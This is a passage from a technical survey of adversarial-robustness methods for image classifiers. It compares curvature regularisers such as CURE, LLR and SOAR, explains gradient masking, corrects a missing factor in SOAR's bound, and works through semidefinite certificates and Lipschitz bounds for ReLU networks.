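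‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖².

This method takes two backward passes per step, compared with about ten for a strong attack. The penalty has no gradient term, and it treats negative curvature, which lowers the loss, the same as positive curvature.

After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy against 20 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A larger WideResNet kept 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also attacked the larger CURE network with 100 steps of PGD, which lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%, and with SPSA, a gradient-free method, which left it at 44.5%. These results suggest that CURE makes networks more robust rather than merely weakening the attack.

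### The largest departure from linearity: LLR

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure how far the loss strays from its first-order expansion anywhere in the box:

γ = max over δ in the box of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − gᵀδ|.

For every δ in the box, the loss then changes by at most |gᵀδ| + γ. This inequality holds for the network's real loss, because γ measures the Taylor error directly. But γ is itself a maximum over the box. If the loss is exactly quadratic, γ is the largest value of ½|δᵀHδ|, which is NP-hard to compute. Qin and colleagues search for this maximum with a few gradient steps, which gives a lower bound on γ, so the inequality may not hold with the value they find.

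The local linearity regulariser (LLR) adds λγ + μ|gᵀδ*| to the loss, where γ is the largest departure from the linear approximation, δ* is the perturbation that the search found, and λ and μ are weights. In the three-variable example with g = (1, −1, 0), the largest departure is 4, at (1, 1, 1). The gradient term is zero there, so the regulariser does not penalise the gradient. The loss also falls by 4 at that point, so the regulariser reduces the departure at a perturbation that no attacker would choose.

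Qin and colleagues also show why a penalty on curvature can do without a separate gradient term. For a softmax classifier,

|gᵀδ| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p_c),

where p_c is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation that treats the network as linear. With p_c = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and no error, the gradient can contribute at most 0.47.

LLR needs fewer search steps than adversarial training. On ImageNet at ε = 4/255, Qin and colleagues trained with LLR in 7 hours using 2 steps, and with adversarial training in 36 hours using 30 steps, on the same 128 processors. Under their strong untargeted attack, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy and adversarial training kept 39.7%. At 16/255, LLR needed 10 steps, had much lower clean accuracy than adversarial training (51.2% compared with 64.1%) and was no more robust (6.1% compared with 6.3%).

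The CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255 uses one architecture with softplus activations. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's predictions on the original and perturbed images. The multi-targeted attack runs separately for each incorrect class, raising that class's logit relative to the correct class's logit.

| Method | Clean | 20-step sign attack | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
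|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11% | 56.76% | 53.96% | 48.79% |
| CURE | 84.31% | 48.56% | 47.28% | 45.43% |
| TRADES | 87.40% | 51.63% | 50.46% | 49.48% |
| LLR | 86.83% | 54.24% | 52.99% | 51.13% |

Adversarial training comes first under the weakest attack and third under the strongest.

### The whole quadratic over a ball: SOAR

SOAR, the second-order adversarial regulariser of Ma and colleagues, keeps both terms of the quadratic model. Its derivation has four steps:

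1. Append a 1 to δ, and build the augmented matrix A from the rows (H, g) and (gᵀ, 1). The rise of the quadratic model is then ½(δ, 1)ᵀA(δ, 1) − ½.
2. Enclose the box in a ball. The vector (δ, 1) has squared length at most dε² + 1, so the rise is at most ½(dε² + 1)λ − ½, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of A in absolute value.
3. Replace λ by the average of ‖Az‖ over Gaussian vectors z, which avoids an eigenvalue computation.
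4. Approximate the product Az by finite differences. Write z = (u, t), with u for the first d entries and t for the last. The first d entries of Az are about (∇ℓ(x + hu) − ∇ℓ(x))/h + tg, and the last is gᵀu + t.

The penalty therefore needs two input gradients for each z, but it never forms H.

The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any of its diagonal entries. A has a 1 in its corner, so λ is at least 1 and the bound in step 2 is at least ½dε². For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, this lower limit is 1.51, even if the loss is flat. A misclassified input has p_c ≤ ½ and therefore a loss of at least ln 2 = 0.69, so the bound must be below 0.69 to prove the label safe. The formula can serve as a penalty but can never certify a CIFAR-10 image at this radius. Replacing the 1 with a smaller number c, and subtracting c/2 at the end instead of ½, would reduce the lower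 limit.

### A missing factor in SOAR's bound

Proposition 1 of the SOAR paper states that the quadratic model's maximum over the box is at most

ℓ(x) + ½(dε² + 1)E‖Az‖ − ½.

A one-variable example shows that this is false as stated. Take the rise δ + ½δ² with d = ε = 1. Its maximum is 1.5, at δ = 1. The gradient and the Hessian are both 1, so all four entries of A are 1. If z = (z₁, z₂), both entries of Az are z₁ + z₂, so ‖Az‖ = √2|z₁ + z₂|. The sum z₁ + z₂ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2, so its average absolute value is 2/√π = 1.128. Hence E‖Az‖ = 1.596, and the stated bound is 1.596 − 0.5 = 1.10, which is less than the maximum of 1.5.

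The error is a missing square. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the identity E‖Az‖² = ‖A‖_F², and ‖A‖_F is never smaller than λ. Without the square, the average E‖Az‖ can be smaller than λ, because the average of a length never exceeds its root mean square.

Multiplying E‖Az‖ by √(π/2), about 1.253, makes the proposition true. Let v be a unit eigenvector for the eigenvalue of absolute value λ. Then ‖Az‖ ≥ |vᵀAz| = λ|vᵀz|, and the average of |vᵀz| is √(2/π), so λ ≤ √(π/2)·E‖Az‖. In the example this gives 1.596 × 1.253 = 2 and a bound of exactly 1.5. Replacing E‖Az‖ with ‖A‖_F, without the factor, also gives a valid bound, and it is never looser than the one above.

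The stated bound fails only when one eigenvalue of A dominates. If a second eigenvalue is at least about 57% as large in absolute value, E‖Az‖ exceeds λ and the proposition holds. The error probably matters little for training, since it changes the strength of the penalty by at most a quarter. But single draws vary around the average. In the one-variable example, ‖Az‖ is below λ for 68% of random draws of z, so a penalty computed from one draw is usually not an upper bound there.

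The next table shows the four methods applied to the three-variable example with g = (1, −1, 0), where the true maximum is 4. The third column gives the number of input gradients needed before each weight update.

| Method | What it keeps | Input gradients | Value on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOAR | ‖g‖₁ | 1 | 2, too low |
| CURE | Curvature along sign(g) | 2 | 4, a squared curvature and not a bound |
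| LLR | Gradient and largest departure | 1 plus the search | 6 with exact maxima |
| SOAR | g and H over a ball | 2 plus the search for a starting point | 6.9 as stated, 8.7 with the factor |

With the exact largest eigenvalue of A (3), the ball gives a bound of 5.5. The Gaussian average is looser because it also includes eigenvalues that cannot raise the loss, such as −2.73.

### How confidence hides an attack

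A network has masked gradients if adversarial examples exist but its gradients are misleading or of little use for finding them. Penalties built from a Taylor expansion can encourage gradient masking, because the derivatives of the cross-entropy loss, and so the penalties, shrink towards zero as the network becomes more confident.

Suppose a two-class network is linear across the box. The correct logit leads by 2 at x, and the attacker can lower this margin by 3, so the input is not robust. Multiplying every logit by 5 changes the estimates but leaves every decision the same.

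| | Original logits | Logits × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at x | 2 | 10 |
| Lowest margin in the box | −1 | −5 |
| Maximum of the quadratic model | 0.96 | 0.006 |
| True worst-case loss | 1.31 | 5.01 |

A defence that trains against the quadratic model can lower its objective by a factor of 160 just by enlarging the logits. A tighter relaxation would not help, because even the exact maximum of the quadratic would be misleading. A first-order bound on the margin itself is −1 before the logits are enlarged and −5 after, so it reveals the failure at either scale.

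Very large margins can also make attacks fail. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_c rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. The correct class's term in the cross-entropy gradient then becomes zero, and PGD may step in the wrong direction.

SOAR counters the vanishing derivatives by shifting the point of expansion. It takes one PGD step from a random start near x, then computes the penalty at the resulting point x′. In the example with enlarged logits, moving halfway to the worst corner lowers the margin from 10 to 2.5 and raises 1 − p_c from 0.00005 to 0.076, so the derivatives are no longer close to zero. But the result again depends on a short search, and a bound centred on x′ covers the original box only if its radius grows by the size of the shift.

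Gradient masking can also occur when the loss surface bends so sharply that a few gradient steps make little progress. Qin and colleagues produced this form by adversarial training with too few PGD steps. With 1 or 2 steps, γ was around 10 and the networks had 0.0% robust accuracy under the multi-targeted attack. With 4 steps, γ was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was 45.91%. Using 16 steps added only 0.23 percentage points. LLR with 2 search steps reached 44.50%, even without its gradient term. Two steps may have been enough because LLR's search targets the sharp bends that defeat a weak attack.

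### SOAR under a different attack

Ma and colleagues trained a ResNet-10 on CIFAR-10 and attacked it at ε = 8/255.

| Method | 20-step PGD | Targeted APGD-DLR |
|---|---|---|
| SOAR | 56.06% | 18.25% |
| Adversarial training | 42.86% | 38.99% |
| FOAR | 32.28% | |

SOAR's accuracy is 13 points higher than adversarial training's against PGD, but 21 points lower against the second attack. The SOAR network is therefore robust on at most 18.25% of the test images, and its 56.06% accuracy against PGD is mostly due to PGD failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

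APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. DLR stands for "difference of logits ratio", the loss that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced with AutoAttack in 2020. To push an input towards class t, the attack maximises

(f_t − f_c)/(f₍₁₎ − ½(f₍₃₎ + f₍₄₎)),

where f₍₁₎, f₍₃₎ and f₍₄₎ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by 5 leaves the ratio unchanged, so confidence cannot hide the way to the boundary.

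AutoAttack combines this attack with three others: APGD on the cross-entropy loss; FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label; and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An input counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four attacks, so SOAR's accuracy under the full ensemble cannot exceed 18.25%.

SOAR's collapse could have several causes. Its cross-entropy gradients may be too small or too poorly aligned to guide PGD. The network may also have learned to resist only the perturbations that cross-entropy leads to, since SOAR uses that loss both to choose x′ and to compute the penalty. Finally, a targeted attack tries several rival classes, while ordinary PGD tends to follow one, but this difference alone lowers the accuracy of adversarial training by only about 4 points. Dividing the logits by a constant before running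 PGD could test the first explanation. If accuracy then fell to about 18%, the network's confidence would be the main cause.

The revised SOAR paper of 2021 limits its claim to perturbations from cross-entropy-based PGD, against which the gains are large. The claim is accurate, but an attacker can choose another loss.

### Which loss the attacker should maximise

Robey, Pappas and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) that the usual min-max objective is itself at fault. Cross-entropy is a surrogate for classification error, chosen because it is smooth and, when suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error. Minimising this bound helps the defender reduce the error, but an attacker who maximises it may not increase the error at all.

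Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, another class 0.09 and the remaining eight 0.10 each. The prediction is still correct, and the cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.11 = 2.21. A second perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and another class 0.51, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy picks the first perturbation and reports that the attack failed.

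Robey and colleagues conclude that training on such perturbations guarantees no improvement in robustness, which is too strong if the maximisation is exact. Every misclassified point has a loss of at least 0.69, so a maximum below 0.69 proves that the input is robust, and the average maximum divided by 0.69 is an upper bound on the share of inputs that an attacker can break. Both results hold even if the maximising perturbation is the wrong one. However, PGD finds only a lower bound on the maximum, so in practice the defender has no such guarantee and may still be training on the wrong perturbation.

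The remedy gives the attacker and the defender different objectives. For each rival class j, the attacker maximises f_j − f_c over the box, then keeps the perturbation with the largest result. An adversarial example exists if and only if f_j − f_c can be positive for some j within the box. The defender then minimises cross-entropy at the chosen perturbation. This attack matched AutoAttack on leading robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Training with it gave about the same robustness as standard adversarial training, but without robust overfitting, the usual decline in robust test accuracy late in training.

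This reformulation is exact, but it doesn't make the maximisation easier. With ten classes, the attacker has nine problems to solve over the box instead of one, and each is still NP-hard in the worst case.

### A quadratic bound in the logits

You and Lee also bound the loss by a quadratic, but in the change of the logits instead of the change of the input. Let Δ = f(x + δ) − f(x), with p and y as in the formula for H. Taylor's theorem gives an exact equation,

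ℓ(x + δ) = ℓ(x) + (p − y)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀSΔ,

provided that the softmax matrix S is evaluated at a suitable point between the old and new logits. Nobody knows which point that is, but it does not matter, because no eigenvalue of S exceeds ½ at any point. So

ℓ(x + δ) ≤ ℓ(x) + (p − y)ᵀΔ + ¼‖Δ‖².

Unlike a Taylor expansion in the input, this bound leaves no approximation error, because the constant ½ holds for every possible set of logits and the real network computes Δ. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* applies the same principle by bounding the network's curvature at every input.

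For the earlier loss ln(1 + e^(10δ − 5)), the Taylor quadratic gave 0.41 at δ = 1, but the true value is 5.01. If the change in margin is split evenly between two logits, so that one falls by 5 and the other rises by 5, the logit bound is 0.007 + 0.067 + ¼ · 50 = 12.57. This is valid but about 2.5 times the true loss. If the correct logit instead fell by 10 and the other stayed fixed, ‖Δ‖² would be 100 and the bound about 25, even though the loss is the same function of δ. Subtracting the mean of Δ from each of its entries removes this dependence on how the change is split, and never loosens the bound.

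The bound is not a certificate, because an ordinary attack chooses δ. It is useful in training because it penalises large changes in the logits even when the loss at that perturbation is low. Training either uses the bound throughout or starts with it and shifts gradually to the usual adversarial loss. N-FGSM is a one-step method that adds strong random noise before its sign step, and FGSM-RS is an older one-step method that starts from a random point in the box. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

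| Attack used in training | Loss | Clean | AutoAttack | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | Usual | 81.21% | 45.17% | 0.58 |
| N-FGSM | Bound throughout | 80.76% | 47.00% | 0.70 |
| FGSM-RS | Usual | 84.32% | 43.34% | 0.86 |
| FGSM-RS | Bound throughout | 71.13% | 38.48% | 1.16 |
| 10-step PGD | Usual | 81.53% | 48.33% | 2.34 |
| 10-step PGD | Bound throughout | 80.24% | 49.91% | 2.64 |
| 10-step PGD | Bound, then usual | 82.78% | 49.02% | 2.64 |

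The gains persist under AutoAttack, unlike SOAR's, but they are small. In a separate comparison, You and Lee list the same N-FGSM baseline at 48.98% instead of 45.17%, a difference about twice as large as the gain. There, the bound raised robust accuracy by 2.7 points at ε = 4/255, 2.3 at 8/255, 1.9 at 12/255 and 0.9 at 16/255. This decline is to be expected, since the bound loosens as the logits move further. With FGSM-RS, the bound made results worse. You and Lee suggest that the one-step attack found poor perturbations and that the penalty smoothed the loss in the wrong places.

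In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same radius, using adversarial training with much larger networks and large numbers of generated training images. That is more than 20 points above any result in these tables, while the choice of bound adds one or two points.

### Checking such a defence

Anyone judging a defence that trains against a bound can start with these checks:

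1. Write down what the bound applies to. It may cover the real loss or a Taylor model, the whole box or one perturbation, and the box around x or around a shifted point.
2. Try the formula on a function of one or two variables whose maximum is easy to find by hand. That takes minutes and is enough to expose the missing factor in SOAR.
3. Multiply the logits by a constant. If the penalty shrinks while every decision stays the same, training may reward confidence instead of robustness.
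4. Attack the margin or another loss that ignores the scale of the logits, and aim at every rival class. Include one attack that uses no gradients.
5. Increase the number of steps, the number of restarts and the radius. Accuracy should level off with more steps and restarts, and it should fall to zero at a large enough radius.
6. Compare with adversarial training on the same network, with the same data and computing time, and repeat the runs to see whether the gain exceeds their spread.

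## Certifying a two-layer network with a semidefinite bound

A Taylor expansion describes the loss near a single point, so a network can keep a Taylor-based penalty low and still be easy to attack. In *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) instead bound the class scores over the whole box. For a network with one hidden layer, their bound is the maximum of an indefinite quadratic over a box. They relax this maximisation to a semidefinite program and train the network to keep the program's optimal value small.

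### From the class scores to a quadratic

Let h(x) be the score of one wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The attacker wins if h becomes positive for any wrong class. In a network with one hidden layer of n units,

h(x) = v₁σ(w₁ᵀx) + … + vₙσ(wₙᵀx).

The vector wⱼ holds the input weights of unit j, and vⱼ is the difference between that unit's output weights for the two classes. The slope of the activation σ must lie between 0 and 1, as it does for ReLU. The derivation then takes four steps:

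1. Follow the straight line from x to x + δ. The rise in h is the average of ∇hᵀδ along the line, and ∇hᵀδ never exceeds ε‖∇h‖₁. The rise is therefore at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient anywhere in the box.
2. Apply the chain rule. The gradient is Σ sⱼvⱼwⱼ, where sⱼ is the slope of unit j, and only the slopes depend on the input. Let each slope range freely from 0 to 1, even if no input produces that combination.
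3. Write the norm as a maximum over signs. For any vector a, ‖a‖₁ is the largest value of tᵀa when every tᵢ lies between −1 and 1. If A is the matrix with columns vⱼwⱼ, the gradient norm is at most the maximum of tᵀAs.
4. Substitute sⱼ = (1 + zⱼ)/2, so that every variable lies between −1 and 1.

The result is

h(x + δ) ≤ h(x) + εG, where G = max ½ Σ tᵢAᵢⱼ(1 + zⱼ).

The quadratic in G has no squared terms, so its Hessian has a zero diagonal and is indefinite unless A is zero. By the corner lemma, some maximiser has every tᵢ equal to ±1 and every hidden unit either fully on or fully off. This quadratic bounds the real network with no Taylor error, unlike the quadratic model of the loss.

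The semidefinite relaxation replaces the constant 1 with an extra sign z₀, then replaces all the signs with unit vectors. Its optimum S is at least G, so an image is certified if h(x) + εS is negative for every wrong class. S depends only on the weights, so one semidefinite program per pair of classes covers every image and every ε. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales h and S equally, so making a network more confident in this way does not certify any more images.

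The matrix printed in the paper mistakenly pairs the constant 1 with the slope variables zⱼ, whereas the formula for G pairs it with the signs tᵢ. For the single unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the printed matrix gives a bound of 1, although the gradient norm reaches 2. *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness* (Wang, Prakriya and Jha, 2022) states the program with the correct matrix.

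### Two inputs and two hidden units

Take the network

h(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

Its gradient is (s₁ − s₂, s₁ + s₂), which has ℓ1 norm |s₁ − s₂| + s₁ + s₂ = 2·max(s₁, s₂), so G = 2.

With unit vectors in place of signs, the relaxation maximises

½[t₁·(z₁ − z₂) + t₂·(2z₀ + z₁ + z₂)].

The best choice puts z₁ and z₂ at 45° on either side of z₀. The two brackets then have lengths √2 and 2 + √2, and t₁ and t₂ point along them, so S = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which is 21% too high. With real slopes, the first gradient entry can be large only if the slopes differ, which makes the second entry smaller. Replacing the slopes with vectors weakens this trade-off.

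Two triangle inequalities make the bound tight again. When every variable is ±1, t₁z₁ − t₁z₂ ≤ 1 − z₁z₂ and t₂z₁ + t₂z₂ ≤ 1 + z₁z₂. Adding these to 2t₂z₀ ≤ 2 shows that the sum in the square brackets is at most 4. The bound is half of that, 2, which equals the true maximum.

At the input (1, −0.5), h is −1. Both units are on, so h equals 2x₂ nearby, and the attacker can raise it by exactly 2ε. The label is safe for every ε below 0.5, but the relaxation certifies it only for ε below 1/2.41 = 0.414.

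### The dual as a training penalty

Solving a semidefinite program at every weight update would be far too slow, so Raghunathan and colleagues train against the dual. Let y be the vector (1, t, z), with N = d + n + 1 entries, and let M be the symmetric matrix for which ¼yᵀMy is the quadratic in G. For every vector c,

S ≤ ¼[N·λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σ max(cᵢ, 0)],

where λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if no eigenvalue is positive. The best c gives equality.

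This bound is the dual certificate of the general relaxation, with the numerical correction included. Because c is unconstrained, gradient descent can adjust it together with the weights. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of the bound for each pair of classes.

Each bound requires one largest-eigenvalue computation. If q is the unit eigenvector for that eigenvalue, the derivative of the eigenvalue with respect to the matrix is qqᵀ, and the chain rule then gives the weight update. The derivative of the bracket with respect to a positive cᵢ is 1 − Nqᵢ², so each step raises the multiplier cᵢ if qᵢ² is greater than 1/N and lowers it if qᵢ² is smaller.

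In the small network, N = 5 and the largest eigenvalue of M is √6. With c = 0, the bound is 5√6/4 ≈ 3.06. The best multipliers, in the order (1, t₁, t₂, z₁, z₂), are 2, 1.41, 3.41, 1.41 and 1.41. They make the eigenvalue term zero, so the bound is a quarter of their sum, or 2.41.

Raghunathan and colleagues compare S with two simpler bounds on the rise, ε√d‖W‖₂‖v‖₂ and ε√d‖W‖_F‖v‖₂. Here W is the matrix of input weights, ‖W‖₂ is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ‖W‖_F is its Frobenius norm. The table lists all the bounds for the small network.

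| Bound on the gradient norm | Value | Certified ε at (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| True maximum G | 2 | 0.5 |
| Semidefinite | 2.41 | 0.414 |
| Spectral norm | 2.83 | 0.354 |
| Dual with c = 0 | 3.06 | 0.327 |
| Frobenius norm | 4 | 0.25 |

### The MNIST result of 2018

The experiment used a network with 500 hidden units on MNIST, so each matrix M had 1,285 rows. The ten classes form 45 pairs, and to save time, each training step picked one class at random and computed eigenvectors only for the nine pairs that include it. The dual variables gave a valid certificate throughout training, almost as good as the one from solving the semidefinite programs exactly. For networks trained in other ways, an exact solution took about 10 minutes per pair, or 8 hours per network.

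The trained network misclassified 4.2% of unperturbed test images. At ε = 0.1, on pixel values between 0 and 1, the certificate proved that no attack could raise the error above 35%, and PGD raised it to about 16%. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 65% and 84%.

The semidefinite bound was tighter than the spectral and Frobenius bounds on all five networks tested. Using either norm as the training penalty worked badly. PGD alone caused more errors on the resulting networks than the certified maximum, under any attack, for the network trained with the semidefinite bound.

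A network of the same size trained with PGD had 11% error under PGD, but its semidefinite bound was far higher. Because the two networks' PGD errors were similar, at 16% and 11%, Raghunathan and colleagues concluded that the shallow architecture did more harm than the looseness of their bound. That comparison concerns how much the penalty raises the network's error under attack, and it doesn't explain the 19-point gap between the PGD error and the certificate.

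At about the same time, Zico Kolter and Eric Wong developed a trainable certificate based on linear programs, and they supplied a network with the same architecture. The table gives error rates at ε = 0.1.

| Network trained with | PGD error | Semidefinite bound | Linear-program bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite penalty | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Linear-program penalty | 22% | 93% | 26% |

The network trained with the linear programs had the better guarantee, 26%, although PGD attacks succeeded on more images against it. Each bound is nearly useless on the network trained for the other, so a poor certificate may mean only that the network wasn't trained for that bound.

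### Why this quadratic is kinder than most

Every product in G multiplies a sign tᵢ by a slope variable or by the constant. The form is therefore bipartite, with the signs in one group and the slopes and the constant in the other, so Grothendieck's inequality guarantees S ≤ 1.783G. For a general indefinite quadratic with 1,285 variables, the guaranteed factor would be about 16.

Raghunathan and colleagues treated the relaxation as a heuristic, and Wang and colleagues supplied the guarantee by recognising that G bounds a Lipschitz constant. The ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of h is the smallest K for which changing every input coordinate by at most r changes h by at most Kr. It equals the largest ℓ1 norm of the gradient over all inputs, and G is the largest value of that norm when the slopes can be chosen freely. The certified radius is the correct class's lead divided by the bound, so the relaxation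 always certifies at least 56% of the radius that G would.

Raghavendra and Steurer proved, assuming the Unique Games Conjecture, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better constant than Grothendieck's K_G for bipartite forms unless P = NP. An OpenAI model has since proved the conjecture, so the result now assumes only that P ≠ NP. Any bipartite form can arise from a network in which each hidden unit has a twin with the same input weights and the opposite output weight. The difference between the twins' slopes then ranges from −1 to 1, like a relaxed sign, so the hardness carries over.

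### What the factor of 1.78 leaves out

The guarantee compares S with G, but G may itself be far above the largest rise an attacker can cause. A network with one input shows why:

h(x) = 10·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

The slope of h is 1 for negative x and 10 for positive x. At x = −1, h is −1, and an attacker with ε = 0.5 can raise it only to −0.5, so the input is robust. But the certificate must cover every input, including positive ones, so it has to allow for a slope of 10. Free slopes also allow both units to be on together, which never happens, and this raises the bound to 11. The certificate therefore allows h to reach −1 + 0.5 · 11 = 4.5. The semidefinite relaxation is exact here, so it adds none of this error.

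No constant factor limits the loss from free slopes. For example, two units with the same input weights and opposite output weights cancel, so the network's output is always zero, yet G is positive. Matt Jordan and Alexandros Dimakis proved in 2020 that approximating the true ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network within any constant factor is NP-hard, so avoiding the loss is also hard.

Wang and colleagues took measurements that help to separate these losses. They trained two-layer networks on MNIST without any robustness penalty and bounded the Lipschitz constant of the score for the digit 8. They also computed the gradient norm at 200,000 random inputs, which gives a lower bound on the true constant. For the two smallest networks, they found G by trying every on-off pattern.

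| Hidden units | Largest sampled norm | G | Semidefinite bound | Product of layer norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 134.8 | 134.8 | 142.2 | 411.9 |
| 16 | 175.2 | 175.2 | 185.2 | 578.5 |
| 64 | 253.9 | not computed | 287.6 | 1,207.7 |
| 256 | 307.0 | not computed | 425.0 | 2,697.4 |

With 8 and 16 units, sampling reached G, so allowing free slopes did not loosen the bound, and the relaxation added about 6%. With 256 units, the bound is 38% above the largest sampled norm. This gap combines the effects of the relaxation, the free slopes and any larger norms the sampling missed.

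Even so, at ε = 0.1 a bound of 425 allows the score to change by 42.5. The sampled norm of 307 would still allow a change of 30.7, so a perfect relaxation would not help much. For a certificate of this kind to be useful, the network needs small gradients everywhere, which is why training against the bound is important.

### Scaling the Lipschitz programs

With more hidden layers, the gradient contains products of slopes from several layers, so the problem is no longer quadratic. Nobody has proved a constant-factor guarantee for its relaxation. Wang and colleagues extended the dual program to such networks. For eight layers, it gave a bound of 8,327, compared with 82 million from the product of layer norms and 1,131 from sampling.

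Most later work on larger networks bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant instead, usually starting from LipSDP, a semidefinite program that Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues published in 2019. For two layers, Wang and colleagues proved that LipSDP is the dual of the natural relaxation and that its bound is at most √(π/2) ≈ 1.25 times the value obtained when the activation slopes can vary freely. Their proof covers LipSDP's simpler version. Patricia Pauli and colleagues showed that the variant expected to give the tightest bounds does not give a valid upper bound.

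Multiplying a Euclidean constant by √d gives a valid bound over the box. For the MNIST networks in the table, this bound is 22% to 33% above the direct ℓ∞ bound, a moderate loss of tightness to accept if only the Euclidean program is fast enough.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, speed up LipSDP with the device used in the 2018 penalty, a redundant limit on the trace of the matrix. This turns the program into an eigenvalue problem that gradient descent can handle. Their method, LipDiff, starts from multipliers that reproduce the product of layer norms, so stopping early never gives a worse bound than that product. On a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, it lowered the bound from 35.5 to 14.8 in 46 minutes, using 60 GB of memory. The standard solver ran out of memory on a smaller MNIST network. For the 2012 ImageNet classifier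 AlexNet, LipDiff split the network into parts and gave a bound 73% below the norm product.

Other methods use the network's layered structure. *ECLipsE* (2024) breaks the large program into one small problem per layer, and its fast variant replaces each problem with a formula. The formulas give valid multipliers for the dual, though not always the best ones. Syed and Hu (2025), in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, derive several more such formulas, for instance by using absolute row sums instead of largest eigenvalues. Nobody can tell in advance which formula will give the tightest bound for a given network, so one computes several bounds and keeps the smallest.

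There is still a trade-off between speed and tightness. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), the fast variant of ECLipsE needs barely more time and memory for deeper networks, but its bounds are usually looser than those of the full version. All these methods also bound the gradient over every possible input, so they lose tightness in the same way as in the one-input example.

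### The same relaxation as an attack

Awasthi and colleagues use a semidefinite program that depends on the input, and round its solution to find adversarial examples. They start from the identity ReLU(a) = (a + |a|)/2, which splits h into a linear part and a weighted sum of absolute values. The two kinds of unit need different treatment:

- If vⱼ is positive, the attacker wants |wⱼᵀ(x + δ)| to be large. This absolute value equals the maximum of yⱼwⱼᵀ(x + δ) over yⱼ between −1 and 1, which introduces products yⱼδᵢ for the program to relax.
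- If vⱼ is negative, the unit contributes a negative multiple of an absolute value. That is already concave, so it needs no relaxation of its own.

A negative optimum certifies the input. Awasthi and colleagues expected their program to give better certificates than that of Raghunathan and colleagues, because theirs takes x into account, but they did not test this. The result for the two-unit network at the input (1, −0.5) supports their expectation. Their program certifies every ε up to about 0.468, while the program that uses only the weights reaches 0.414. The true limit is 0.5.

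If the optimum is positive, the attack draws a random Gaussian vector and uses it to round the solution to a perturbation. Rounding enlarges the perturbation, so Awasthi and colleagues solve the program for a smaller box, with 7% of the intended radius in one experiment and 20% in another. They have no guarantee that depends only on the network, unlike their result for quadratic classifiers.

They tested the attack on an adversarially trained MNIST network with 1,024 hidden units, and sorted the test images by whether PGD had succeeded. To save time, they targeted only the class with the second-highest score.

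| Radius | Images tested | Semidefinite attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 300 random images that PGD broke | 297 |
| 0.3 | 800 random images that PGD failed to break | 244 |
| 0.01 | All 138 images that PGD broke | 138 |
| 0.01 | The 100 images with the smallest lead that PGD failed to break | 45 |

At radius 0.3, about 30% of the images that count as robust under PGD are therefore not robust. We can infer less about the whole test set from the figure of 45 at radius 0.01, because those images were the easiest targets. PGD was also the only attack used for comparison, and a stronger gradient attack, with more restarts or a margin-based loss, might have found many of the same examples.

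Each program took about 200 seconds on a desktop computer. At that speed, certifying all 10,000 MNIST test images against the nine wrong classes for each image would take 208 days. The certificate that depends only on the weights takes 8 hours for the whole network.

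## Certifying deeper networks

The two-layer certificate bounds the gradient over every possible input, and with more layers that gradient is no longer quadratic in the slopes. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, avoid both problems by treating every hidden value as a variable, which works because quadratic constraints can describe the ReLU function.

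### ReLU as a quadratic constraint

A number z equals max(a, 0) exactly when

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a and z(z − a) = 0.

The equation allows only z = 0 and z = a, and the inequalities rule out the smaller of the two. The box can be described similarly, since a coordinate x lies between l and u exactly when (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, or equivalently x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu.

The attacker maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class, subject to these constraints for every input coordinate and hidden unit. The objective is linear in the last hidden layer, and the quadratic terms are now in the constraints. This formulation describes the real network without Taylor error, for any number of layers, so solving it exactly is NP-hard.

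As usual, we relax the problem by collecting the constant 1, the inputs and the hidden values in a vector v and replacing vvᵀ with a positive semidefinite matrix P. All the constraints are linear in the entries of P, so the result is a semidefinite program. If its optimum is negative for every wrong class, the image is certified.

### One neuron

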